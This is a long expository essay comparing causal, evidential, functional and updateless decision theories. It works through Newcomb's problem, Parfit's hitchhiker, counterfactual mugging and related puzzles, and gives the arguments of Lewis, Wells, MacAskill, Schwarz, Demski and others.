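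*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a different argument for the same advice. It treats the puzzles as involving something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. On this view, the hitchhiker pays because her past self in the desert needed her to. Many people may find that easier to accept, but it no longer implies that CDT calculates wrongly, and it gives someone who feels no loyalty to her past self no reason to pay.

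### Not paying to avoid information

Another argument concerns the value of information. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off, since she could always ignore it. A follower of EDT breaks this rule in the transparent Newcomb problem. Blindfolded, she in effect faces the original problem, so she takes one box and expects $990,000. If she can see the boxes, she expects $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. A follower of FDT expects $990,000 with the blindfold and $990,010 without it, because seeing the boxes lets her take the $1,000 on the rare occasions when the other box is empty.

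This is a serious objection to EDT, but it does not apply to CDT in this problem. A follower of CDT takes both boxes and expects $11,000 whether or not she can see them, so she has no reason to buy a blindfold.

Information can also harm an agent who follows one of the newer theories when other people respond to what the agent knows. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players, A and B, each name a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing. A knows that B can predict A's number perfectly. A can therefore name 9, because B will foresee this and B's best answer is then 1. The post discusses a human in A's position and a follower of UDT in B's, and calls it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. If B could not predict A, and A knew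 that, naming 9 would be much riskier for A.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents never assign negative value to information. This is plausible when an agent can ignore what she learns and nobody else reacts to her having learned it. In the numbers game, A does react, and privately ignoring the forecast would not help B if A still expected B to use it.

### Getting more of what one wants

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the other two arguments get their force from the argument from utility, that followers of FDT get more of what they want. They ask the reader to imagine learning that a beloved daughter follows FDT. They argue that supporters of any of the theories should be pleased, because she will probably do better in life, and that it would be strange if a different theory were correct and loving parents had reason to hide it from their children.

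The example is persuasive when the daughter has yet to face her problems. It is less persuasive if she is already in the city with the $1,000 for the driver in her hand. A parent who cared only about her wealth and followed CDT would be glad that she had been willing to pay, but would now hope that she changes her mind. In Schwarz's restatement of the argument, whether a *pattern* of behaviour is rational depends on how good it is for the agent. A causal decision theorist can agree that the pattern is good for the agent and still deny that every act in it is rational.

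Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the argument to cases without an unusual predictor. In one, ten people can each spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if all ten are known to follow CDT, none will vote unless they already expect the others to. Followers of FDT recognise that they all reason the same way, so they vote.

CDT does better in this example than the description suggests. Voting costs a thousandth of the possible prize, so a follower of CDT votes if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the other nine will. Ten followers of CDT who expect one another to vote will therefore all vote, and each will be right to by her own theory. FDT adds a reason to vote that doesn't depend on such expectations. This is an advantage, but a smaller one than in Parfit's hitchhiker, where followers of CDT can't reach the good outcome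 just by expecting it.

#### Greene's success-first criterion

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, makes the argument from utility more precise. Limited abilities, false beliefs or bad luck may keep an agent from reaching her goals, but Greene finds it odd to count her rationality as another obstacle. Among agents with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best should count as the most rational. Greene calls theories built on this idea "success-first".

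The approach builds on work by the economist Thomas Schelling. In one of his examples, two people in separate rooms each name one side of a coin, and both win a prize if they name the same side. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either side. If they pick at random, they win half the time, but most people say "heads" and so win more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever its rationale.

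Greene compares decision theorists to scientists who test drugs, because both vary one thing, control for others and observe the result, though decision theorists do this in thought experiments. In Newcomb's problem, they can vary either the agent's act or the decision theory she uses. If they vary the act and hold fixed everything it does not cause, including the forecast, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. If they vary the theory, the forecast changes too, and followers of theories that recommend one-boxing usually get the million, even when the boxes are transparent. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the agent's act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion, so a theory that recommends abstaining only deprives her of the pleasure of smoking. Varying the theory therefore favours both one-boxing and smoking, and it relies only on ordinary causation.

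The agent may have false beliefs, so Greene first constructs what he calls an idealized experimental resolution. He imagines a situation where the real chances match the agent's probabilities, and works out the average results there. He also sets aside problems that reward or punish an agent for the theory she uses rather than for what she does or would do.

Greene accepts that one can coherently vary acts instead, and that two-boxing does better on that test. He thinks that those who judge rationality by the effects of acts should admit that rational agents end up worse off in Newcomb's problem. In his earlier dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), he describes standard decision theory as requiring agents to give priority to their perspective at the time of decision. Someone who agrees with this requirement can accept all his results about average wealth and still take both boxes.

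His criterion may also not support everything FDT recommends. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent's decision theory does not cause her twin to have the same one. If we change her theory and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, her twin's choice stays the same, and she gains $1,000 by following a theory that leads her to defect. A theory that leads her to cooperate is better for her only if we change her twin's theory too. One can defend changing both, since otherwise they would no longer be twins, but that defence relies on more than the causal effects of adopting a theory.

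#### Topper's evolutionary simulation

Topper puts competing ways of deciding into a simulated population. The program pairs agents at random to play games and adds up their winnings. Agents who earn more are more likely to reproduce, and those who earn less to die. Topper suggests, for example, a population of 10,000, with 100 rounds of play before each round of reproduction, 1% of agents reproducing, 1% dying, and 0.1% changing type at random.

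In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. The starting population is split equally among players who always defect, players who always cooperate, and players who follow FDT. The defectors stand in for followers of CDT, who would defect here against anyone. Before each game, each player receives a signal of the opponent's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and otherwise equally likely to indicate either of the other two types.

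Followers of FDT do best by cooperating when the signal indicates another follower of FDT and defecting otherwise. From these rules one can work out the average payoffs in the first generation:

| | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against a follower of FDT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.10 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.10 |
| Follower of FDT | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.80 |

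FDT followers do slightly worse than defectors against the other two types, because they sometimes cooperate by mistake, but they gain much more when they meet one another. If the cooperators died out, FDT followers would still earn more than defectors as long as they made up more than about 6% of the population. Topper reports that FDT performs well on classical games like this one and argues that its advantage is robust.

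Much of the advantage follows from the design, because the signals let an agent's way of deciding influence how others treat her. If the signals were no better than chance, FDT would recommend defecting, and its followers would earn the same as the defectors. The population also doesn't include impostors, who would look like followers of FDT but defect, and would do very well at first. Topper also leaves out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity. But followers of EDT who could recognise one another would take their own cooperation as evidence that the other would cooperate, so the game gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT.

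Topper hopes that the simulation will help to dissolve disputes about what rationality means. It can show that a disposition to cooperate or to pay spreads under certain conditions. But critics, Topper notes, ask why an agent who is already in a bad situation should act to make that situation less likely, and the number of her descendants doesn't answer that question.

### Why no policy beats the one that UDT selects

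For UDT, there is also a general result that doesn't depend on a list of cases. Consider a class of problems in which the probability of each outcome depends only on the policy the agent follows, and not on how she arrived at it. Each policy π then has a single expected utility by the prior, EU(π). Let π* be the policy that UDT1.1 selects, and let π_T be the policy that followers of some other theory T end up following. UDT1.1 selects the policy with the highest expected utility of all those available. Since π_T is one of these,

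EU(π*) ≥ EU(π_T)

No theory can therefore lead to a policy with higher expected utility by the prior than π*. In Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem, CDT and EDT lead to policies with strictly lower expected utility. UDT1.1 thus weakly dominates both theories over this class of problems, which, according to section one, is the most that can be shown for a newer theory.

The result is nearly true by definition, because its standard for judging policies is the same quantity that UDT1.1 maximises. A follower of CDT can similarly prove that no act now open to her has a higher causal expected utility than the one she chooses. Neither result settles which quantity an agent should maximise. The UDT result does have some force against followers of CDT, because they also rank policies by the prior when deciding how to bind themselves. The UDT result does not extend to the published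 version of FDT, which can miss the best combination of outputs, as Dai's first rule did in the coin case.

The inequality also depends on the prior. If the hitchhiker believes that the driver can read her, but he actually gives everyone a lift, her policy of paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. Most mistakes in a prior matter less as evidence comes in, and this is often true for an updateless agent too, as in the urn case. But an updateless agent may accept a loss in her actual situation for the sake of a gain in another that she now knows isn't actual. If her prior gave that other situation too much weight, her observations won't correct the mistake.

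With several agents, a policy may not have a definite expected utility until we know how the others will respond. Suppose B's policy in the numbers game is to name 5 whatever A does. If A can foresee this, A should also name 5, and B gets $5. If A has already decided on 9, expecting B to give way, B gets nothing. We can't compare B's policies until we know which of these would happen. If both players follow UDT, each player's best policy may depend on the other's.

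Excluding such games from the class would weaken the claim. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a name for theories of this family. In a discussion of *LDT and everything else can be irrational*, one participant says these theories are probably the best for fair problems. Another objects that if playing against an LDT agent doesn't count as a fair problem, LDT agents should not count as fair agents either. He compares the first participant's claim to calling a hare the best racer in a race open only to tortoises.

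The result also assumes that the agent can work out what each policy is worth. Suppose she can bet on whether some enormous number is prime. One of her policies is certain to win, but she may not have time to find out which. She may then choose a policy that only seems best to her, and the proof guarantees nothing about that policy. In Newcomb's problem, she also has to value policies she will not choose, which means supposing that her decision procedure returns an output it does not return. The theorem takes the probabilities for such policies as given, although in UDT they come from a "mathematical intuition" that is unfinished.

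### Results by problem

The table compares the theories on the problems introduced so far. The predictor and the driver are right 99% of the time, and both twins follow the same theory. In counterfactual mugging, the coin is fair and the predictor is perfect. Amounts are expected values before the agent makes any observation, except in the smoking lesion problem, where they are the gain from smoking.

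In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a published conversation among researchers, Demski notes that FDT may or may not be updateless. He says that a version that updates is basically TDT, and that TDT, unlike UDT, gets counterfactual mugging wrong. The last column therefore covers only the updateless version of FDT.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT and updateless FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
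| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes: $11,000 | Takes one box: $990,000 | Takes one box: $990,000 | Takes one box: $990,000 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defects: $1,000 | Cooperates: $1,000,000 | Cooperates: $1,000,000 | Cooperates: $1,000,000 |
| Smoking lesion | Smokes: gains $1,000 | Abstains, on the usual reading: gains nothing | Smokes: gains $1,000 | Smokes: gains $1,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuses to pay: loses $990,000 | Refuses to pay: loses $990,000 | Refuses to pay: loses $990,000 | Pays: loses $10,990 |
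| Transparent Newcomb problem | Takes both boxes: $11,000 | Takes both boxes: $11,000 | Takes both boxes: $11,000 | Leaves the $1,000 if the other box is full: $990,010 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses to pay: nothing | Refuses to pay: nothing | Refuses to pay: nothing | Pays: half the prize minus half the payment |

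## The case for causal decision theory

Followers of CDT know that they end up with less money than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. They hold that one-boxers are richer because the predictor offered them more, and that nobody gains by leaving the $1,000 behind. They can also agree that being the sort of agent the newer theories describe is often an advantage, but they deny that this makes everything such an agent does rational.

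### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The argument from wealth got its usual name from Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis, a two-boxer, replies that he never had a choice about the million. His box was already empty when he came to choose, since "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He follows Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published their version of CDT in 1978, in concluding that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards the irrationality she predicts, irrational people will get rich. Lewis prefers to say that she "pre-rewards" them, because the money is in place before anyone chooses.

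Yudkowsky and Soares credit James Joyce with a similar defence based on the smoking lesion. If abstaining from smoking is irrational because it can't remove a lesion, then one-boxing is also irrational, because it can't fill a box after the predictor has left.

Two-boxers add that every one-boxer could have had $1,000 more. Some one-boxers accept this. In *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the one-boxer agrees that taking both boxes would have made her $1,000 richer but still thinks she chose well. A hundred one-boxers together forgo $100,000, while a hundred two-boxers forgo nothing. A causal decision theorist judges a choice by how much it adds to what the agent would get either way, and by that measure the one-boxers did worse.

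Wells supports this in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer looks at each person and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judges that the person has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and makes $1,000. The difference in their earnings does not show that one-boxing is rational. Blue is rich because of his eye colour, and he would make $1,000 more each time if he took both boxes. EDT also recommends taking both boxes, because people who know their own eye colour learn nothing about the box from their choice.

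Suppose Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells argues that one-boxers owe their money to this property, just as Blue owes his to his eyes. An agent can't control the circumstances in which she chooses, so they shouldn't affect our verdict on her choice.

The comparison is less damaging to the newer theories than it looks. If Green becomes a one-boxer, the observer will still see green eyes. But someone who becomes a firm one-boxer before the brain scan may well have the property the predictor is looking for, in which case her way of deciding has helped to produce her circumstances. Wells can answer that the scan is over by the time she chooses, but the theories disagree about whether that matters.

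#### Wealth as a test when everyone has the same chances

Wells thinks that wealth indicates rationality when people have equal opportunities. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and people can either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, those who take it for free gain $1,000 and those who pay lose $2,000. Both groups had the same options, so those who paid are poorer because they chose badly.

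He then adds a predictor who forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box. She arrives after the coin has settled its contents, and she controls a light:

| | Predictor expects the agent to take the box for free | Predictor expects the agent to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | Light on | She tosses a coin to decide |
| Box holds the bill | She tosses a coin to decide | Light off |

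The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. A follower of EDT who sees that the light is on reasons as follows. If she buys, the predictor must have expected it, and the light could then be on only if the box holds the cheque. Buying therefore gets her $3,000 for certain. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is two-thirds, so she can expect 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. So she buys. If the light is off, she loses $4,000 for certain by taking the box for free, but her expected loss from buying is about $3,667, so she buys in that case too.

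Before she looks, she can foresee all this and knows that she will lose $2,000 on average if she buys regardless of what the light shows. So she pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free either way and gains $1,000.

This is a better argument for CDT than any appeal to Newcomb's problem, because the coin gives everyone the same chances. But it works only against EDT. Buying never changes what is in the box, so the best policy, judged by the prior, is never to buy, and a follower of UDT also gains $1,000.

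#### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality by imagining a rule of always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make everyone who follows this rule rich. We could fairly say that she was rewarding a bad theory, because the rule does badly in most other problems. Two-boxers can't say the same about FDT unless they have other evidence against it. Joyce's comparison with the smoking lesion is fair against someone who takes one box and abstains from smoking, but a follower of FDT smokes.

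Lewis didn't expect his reply to convince one-boxers. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a predictor can make irrational people rich, and concluded that they could not. Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave $1,000,000 only for people she expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. Her announcement contradicts itself in every case. If that choice is one-boxing, taking one box becomes excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it after all. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing. If EDT is indifferent, she never leaves a million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and EDT isn't indifferent.

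A follower of EDT can therefore consistently believe that rational people never end up poorer for being rational, except by surprise. Lewis called the result a standoff. The same reasoning works for FDT if the output of the decision function replaces the act. *Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument from wealth doesn't resolve the debate over CDT.

### Whether dominance is neutral ground

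People who claim that each one-boxer left $1,000 behind assume that the opaque box would have held the same amount if she had taken both boxes. Followers of FDT think the forecast would have been different in that case, so they deny that she gave up anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT is wrong about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. They imagine a two-boxer who walks away from a perfect predictor with $1,000 and says she would have got nothing by taking only one box. They object that her answer requires the perfect predictor to have made a mistake.

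Lewis distinguishes ordinary counterfactuals from "backtracking" ones, which change the past to fit a change in the present, and he finds only the ordinary kind persuasive. Schwarz defends the ordinary reading in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose the opaque box is empty, the agent can't affect it, and the predictor has been wrong before. In ordinary English, if she took only that box, she would get an empty box. Schwarz allows that a backtracking reading becomes available when the predictor is very reliable, but he argues that agents' long-run earnings have no bearing on what the sentence means. He also denies that CDT has to hold the agent's decision function fixed while changing her act. When we suppose that she takes one box, we can also suppose that her function returns "one box".

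The appeal to dominance assumes CDT's account of what would happen under each choice, and the complaint against it assumes FDT's, so neither argument is neutral. Ordinary English favours CDT's account when the predictor is fallible, but that doesn't settle which suppositions should guide a choice. Schwarz himself recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares drop their claims about English and define FDT directly in terms of the supposition that FDT returns a certain output.

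Some defenders of two-boxing no longer rely on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells hold that the causal dominance principle is false and offer counterexamples. They argue for two-boxing from a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value. A follower of FDT will probably still object, because comparing actual values also takes the contents of the boxes as given.

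### What a follower of CDT would turn herself into

If it pays to be a one-boxer, a follower of CDT has a reason to become one, provided that she can still influence the prediction. Suppose that on Monday she can change how she makes decisions, and she knows that she will face two Newcomb problems on Friday. One predictor scanned her brain on Sunday and has already prepared his boxes, while the other will scan it on Tuesday. Each is right 99% of the time.

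If a causal decision theorist becomes a one-boxer on Monday, this will cause Tuesday's predictor to expect one-boxing, which raises the expected value of that problem from $11,000 to $990,000. It can't change what Sunday's predictor has already put in his box, so one-boxing there would just cost her $1,000. She therefore makes herself someone who takes one box from Tuesday's predictor and both from Sunday's, as Sunday's predictor will usually have foreseen.

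| | Sunday's predictor | Tuesday's predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of CDT who can't rewrite herself | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| Follower of CDT who rewrites herself on Monday | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Follower of FDT | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

She gets half of what she would have gained by following FDT all along. She would get all of it if both scans were on Tuesday and none of it if both were on Sunday. Her choice depends on when the predictor gets his information, not on when he fills the box, so she will still take both boxes if he fills the box on Wednesday but relies only on Sunday's scan.

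Soares and Fallenstein describe how, in general, a follower of CDT who can rewrite herself at some time t will become an agent who always does what would have been best according to the causal relations as they stood at t. She doesn't have to foresee each problem individually, because one rewriting covers every forecast it can still influence.

Soares and Fallenstein also consider an agent who will be copied and then play the twin prisoner's dilemma against her copy. If she can rewrite herself before she is copied, she will make herself someone who cooperates with her copies. Both copies inherit this disposition, so each gets $1,000,000. If the chance comes just after she is copied, each copy reasons that rewriting herself won't affect the other and would only lose her $1,000. Neither rewrites herself, so each gets $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein object that this reasoning neglects the logical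 fact that if one copy rewrites herself, the other will too. Followers of FDT cooperate in both cases.

How much more the newer theories can offer depends on the agent's situation. An agent who has no close duplicates, and whom nobody has yet studied in detail, could get almost all of those theories' benefits by rewriting her decision procedure once, provided she is able to and does it in time.

### Whether a theory may advise its own replacement

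Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "unstable under reflection", because its followers would choose to stop following it. They consider the objection that designers needn't look for a better decision theory if the agent can find one herself. They use the example of the copies to reply that an agent who starts with CDT will choose a successor that still ignores any connection already in place when she makes the change.

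The causal decision theorists Burgess and Joyce accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time in this way. Frank Arntzenius was stricter in 2008, holding that a rational agent shouldn't be able to foresee that her future desires will conflict with her present ones. He used this requirement against EDT, whose followers will pay not to look inside the boxes.

A decision theory can't be defective merely because it sometimes recommends switching to a different one. FDT does this too. If a mind reader will fine anyone who follows FDT $1,000,000, then by FDT's own standard its followers should switch to something else if they can do so in time. Nor does it count for much that a theory recommends itself, since the rule "never change how you decide" does so in every situation.

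The objection to CDT has to be the narrower one that it advises its own replacement even when others care only about what the agent does, not which theory led her to do it. A causal decision theorist can reply, as with the hitchhiker's contract, that rewriting oneself is useful only for what it causes. This defence is coherent, but it means accepting that the agent will treat two otherwise identical predictors differently because they scanned her on different dates.

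In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time, and sketch some basic results for several versions of UDT. The need to look for such conditions suggests that updateless agents don't automatically keep their theory either. In *Extracting money from causal decision theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) raise a separate objection to CDT, that its followers voluntarily make choices that lose money on average.

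### Rational dispositions and rational acts

Philosophers debated rational dispositions well before TDT. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier considered people who are disposed to cooperate with others of the same disposition. If people can recognise one another's dispositions well enough, these cooperators do better than people who always pursue their own advantage. Gauthier concluded that the disposition is rational, and that acting on it is therefore rational even when breaking the agreement would benefit them more. Schwarz notes that FDT closely resembles both Gauthier's proposal and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory".

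Derek Parfit rejected the second step. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Parfit argues that taking the drug is rational, but that what the man does under its influence is irrational. On this view, it is rational for the hitchhiker in the desert to make herself someone who pays, even though paying is irrational once she reaches the city.

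Gauthier later adopted a position between these two. In a 1994 article he held, roughly, that an agent should carry out a plan only as long as she is better off doing so than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker still pays, because being $1,000 poorer is better than dying in the desert. But Alice, whose threat failed to stop Bob from stealing, doesn't retaliate, because retaliating would leave her 300 down, and without the threat she would have lost at most 100. UDT, however, recommends retaliating if the policy was good according to the prior. So someone can think CDT is wrong about the hitchhiker without accepting everything the updateless theories recommend.

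#### MacAskill's global CDT

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill applies a more general version of Parfit's distinction to FDT. He separates a *criterion of rightness*, which determines whether an act is right, from a *decision procedure*, which an agent uses to decide what to do. In chess, for example, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly, so she follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early.

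MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria of rightness for acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that *agents* who follow FDT collect more utility. Their argument is about which decision procedure to have, and MacAskill doubts that it favours FDT even on that question, because the best procedure depends on what the world is like. In a world where people who follow FDT are burned at the stake, for example, nobody should want to follow it. He also expects the best procedure for a real person to consist mostly of rough rules, because none of the three theories is practical to calculate with from moment to moment.

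His alternative, *global CDT*, applies CDT to everything we might want to evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act while a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because others can tell what she is like or because she will meet them again. He rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" for this combination because the act of cooperating is irrational and only the disposition behind it is rational.

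Global CDT explains why a causal decision theorist might want her daughter to grow up as someone who pays the driver. But it doesn't recommend everything that FDT does. In a single game against an exact twin, with no reputation at stake, a disposition to cooperate has no good effects for the agent, so global CDT doesn't recommend it. The disposition it recommends may also change partway through a problem. Being a payer causes the driver to help in the desert, but once the hitchhiker reaches the city it only costs $1,000, so global CDT would recommend dropping the disposition if the hitchhiker could do so at no cost.

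There is also some doubt about whether FDT answers a different question. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a principle for action and claim that one-boxing is the rational choice, not merely what a well-designed agent would do. They would have to give up that claim to accept MacAskill's reconciliation. MacAskill would still object to the acts FDT recommends, above all because it can recommend that an agent take a box in which she can see a bomb.

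In a comment on a draft, Demski suggested that the relevant measure of success is expected utility by the prior. MacAskill replies with the example of someone whose prior favours avocado sandwiches over hummus, but who has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. She should obviously choose hummus, even though avocado has the higher expected utility by her prior. Demski answers that the prior should be used to compare policies. By her prior, the policy of choosing whichever sandwich she turns out to like is better than always choosing avocado, so UDT also recommends hummus. His reply works because UDT gives the same answer here as updating does, as it did with the urn.

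### Schwarz on who fares better

Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors then rejected it. In the published version of his report, he argues that it isn't clear that followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT.

In Schwarz's main example, a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin the agent, who can keep it quiet by paying $1. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that he can't prove this from premises that defenders of FDT would accept.

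The $1 payment makes the example less typical than it seems. If exposure costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer approaches nearly everyone who would pay, then judged by the prior probabilities, refusing is better only if she approaches fewer than about one in a million of those who would refuse. Schwarz stipulates that she is extremely reliable, but with a less reliable blackmailer, a follower of FDT would pay the dollar too.

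The disagreement is clearer if she asks for more money. Suppose she demands $100,000, and approaches 99 of every 100 people who would pay and one of every 100 who would refuse. A hundred payers lose $9,900,000 between them, while a hundred refusers lose $1,000,000. But that $1,000,000 all comes from the one refuser she approaches, who loses ten times as much as each payer she approaches. Advocates of FDT compare the two groups of a hundred. Schwarz prefers to compare people who face the same decision, however they came to face it, and by that measure selfish followers of CDT generally do better.

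Schwarz accepts that the other comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But he thinks the result depends on the environment, and he describes a case about having children in which he believes FDT's followers have much worse lives. An engineer could also get FDT's benefits by changing what the agent wants. A twin who follows CDT will stay silent if she cares about the other's prison sentence as much as her own. A follower of CDT who is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in to blackmail will refuse, and blackmailers will leave him alone. Schwarz says he would build a follower of CDT who cares what happens to others for a world like ours. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

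If we are asking what a selfish agent should do, changing the agent's aims changes the problem instead of solving it. But Schwarz is replying to the suggestion that evolution or a sensible engineer would favour FDT, and making agents care about others is another way to get most of the same results. One drawback is that a man who would rather be ruined than give in will also refuse when his refusal deters nobody.

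Schwarz adds that representation theorems, as well as intuitions about cases, support standard decision theory. These theorems show that an agent whose preferences meet certain basic conditions acts as though she were maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares claim they can adapt Joyce's theorem for CDT to their own theory. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires an agent's probabilities to stay coherent when she supposes that she performs an act, and supposing that a fixed function returns a different output may make them incoherent. Until someone proves such a theorem for FDT, CDT has an argument from general principles that FDT lacks.

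### Whether both sides can be right

The July 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post that treats these puzzles as cooperation with one's past self goes further than MacAskill in separating the two projects. It proposes keeping the name "decision theory" for the study of which choices are rational and calling the newer theories "commitment theory", the study of how agents should bind themselves, including to acts that are irrational when the time comes. The post invites readers to make one general commitment, to act in whatever way it would have been good to commit to beforehand. From then on they would behave much like followers of FDT, without having to believe that a present choice affects a past forecast.

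The author regards this commitment as good by definition, but a causal decision theorist has no reason to agree. Committing to one-boxing before Sunday's scan would have been good, but committing on Monday costs $1,000 and, by causal standards, gains nothing. The author replies that people hardly ever face this difficulty, because nobody has yet predicted them in enough detail for the date of the commitment to matter. That seems right for most people, though not for someone with an exact twin.

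The author also argues that commitment theory goes beyond global CDT. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging was always bound to land as it did, and the agent never anticipated the problem. Once she knows the result, there is no real possibility left in which being willing to pay would earn her anything. Evaluating her dispositions by their effects therefore gives her no reason to pay, but the general commitment does. Still, the author doesn't think the new name succeeds, and suspects that defending the newer theories requires metaphysical claims that the name was meant to avoid.

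Demski opposes this approach in *Coherent Care* (2026). He quotes MacAskill's remarks on global CDT as an example of the view that UDT and CDT don't compete because UDT concerns policies and CDT concerns acts. His objection starts from the idea that a decision problem should include a full account of how an agent gets into the situation, so that one can insert any decision procedure and work out what happens. Philosophers often describe only the agent's beliefs, aims and options at one moment.

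The smoking lesion problem can't be set up for followers of CDT who know how they decide. They all smoke, with or without the lesion, so smoking isn't evidence of the lesion among them, and the problem's statistics don't hold for them. The transparent Newcomb problem doesn't have this difficulty, because the predictor can work out what an agent with any decision procedure would do on seeing a full box, and fill the box accordingly.

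Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for an agent when the beliefs it gives her match what happens to agents like her. If we judge procedures by their average results on such problems, UDT's policy, which includes leaving the $1,000, is the best one. Demski concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers give competing answers to the same question.

A causal decision theorist can refuse to judge procedures by their average results, because she thinks those results partly reflect what agents were offered. She can also follow Lewis, whom Demski quotes, in holding that decision theory should advise people who are only partly rational and may not know how they decide. Such people can face the smoking lesion problem. Demski replies that a designer has no reason to build in such a flaw. This reply will persuade only those who already see decision theory as a matter of design.

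Demski also acknowledges a weakness in his own position. UDT requires a prior, which the decision problem doesn't supply, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs, plus causal information for CDT. A stricter definition of calibration, on which an agent must always allow that she may exist only in a predictor's imagination, is also more favorable to theories that update. He prefers the looser definition because it seems to cover more problems, but he could imagine concluding that the two are equivalent.

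His other argument is that good advice shouldn't set an agent's decisions against one another, because he thinks of an agent as a collection of related decisions with a continuing purpose. Global CDT does this to the hitchhiker. In the desert she should make sure that she will pay, and in the city she should avoid paying if she can, although her aims are the same throughout. A causal decision theorist may answer that the driver's offer creates the conflict and that an accurate theory has to include it.

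Demski leaves some room for that answer. An agent may care only about the world where the coin landed as it did, and she can then refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without working against any goal she shares with her earlier self. If she treats every fact she learns this way, she updates on everything, as followers of CDT and EDT do.

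## The case for evidential decision theory

Followers of EDT also take one box and cooperate with their twins, and Dai's first updateless rule is EDT's formula with the observations left out. If EDT could keep those gains and avoid the losses that critics attribute to it, there would be little need for a new theory of what depends on a decision. EDT's defenders argue that the best-known loss, in the smoking lesion problem, is an illusion. The loss in XOR blackmail is harder to explain away, but followers of EDT avoid it if they judge policies by the prior.

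### Choosing by conditional probability alone

To use EDT, an agent needs to know only how probable each outcome is given each act. To use CDT, she also needs to know what causes what. FDT requires a diagram of what depends on the output of her decision procedure, and nobody yet has a satisfactory method for drawing one. An evidentialist can therefore claim to win the million in Newcomb's problem with fewer assumptions than FDT requires.

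Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, counts it as a merit of EDT that its advice doesn't depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. A student deciding whether to study can use "pass" and "fail" as her states and get sensible advice from EDT. Lewis's version of CDT weighs states by their unconditional probability, so with these states it would recommend not studying. To use it properly, she would first have to find states that her act doesn't influence, such as "I will pass only if I study".

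Evidentialists also object to the values that CDT assigns to actions. Suppose an agent who follows CDT is 99% sure that her exact twin will defect. She values cooperating at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But she also knows that if she cooperates, her twin will too, and she will leave with $1,000,000, so $10,000 is not what she would expect to get by cooperating. Causal decision theorists reply that the $10,000 measures something else, namely what cooperating would bring about. Evidentialists ask why anyone should base a choice on that quantity.

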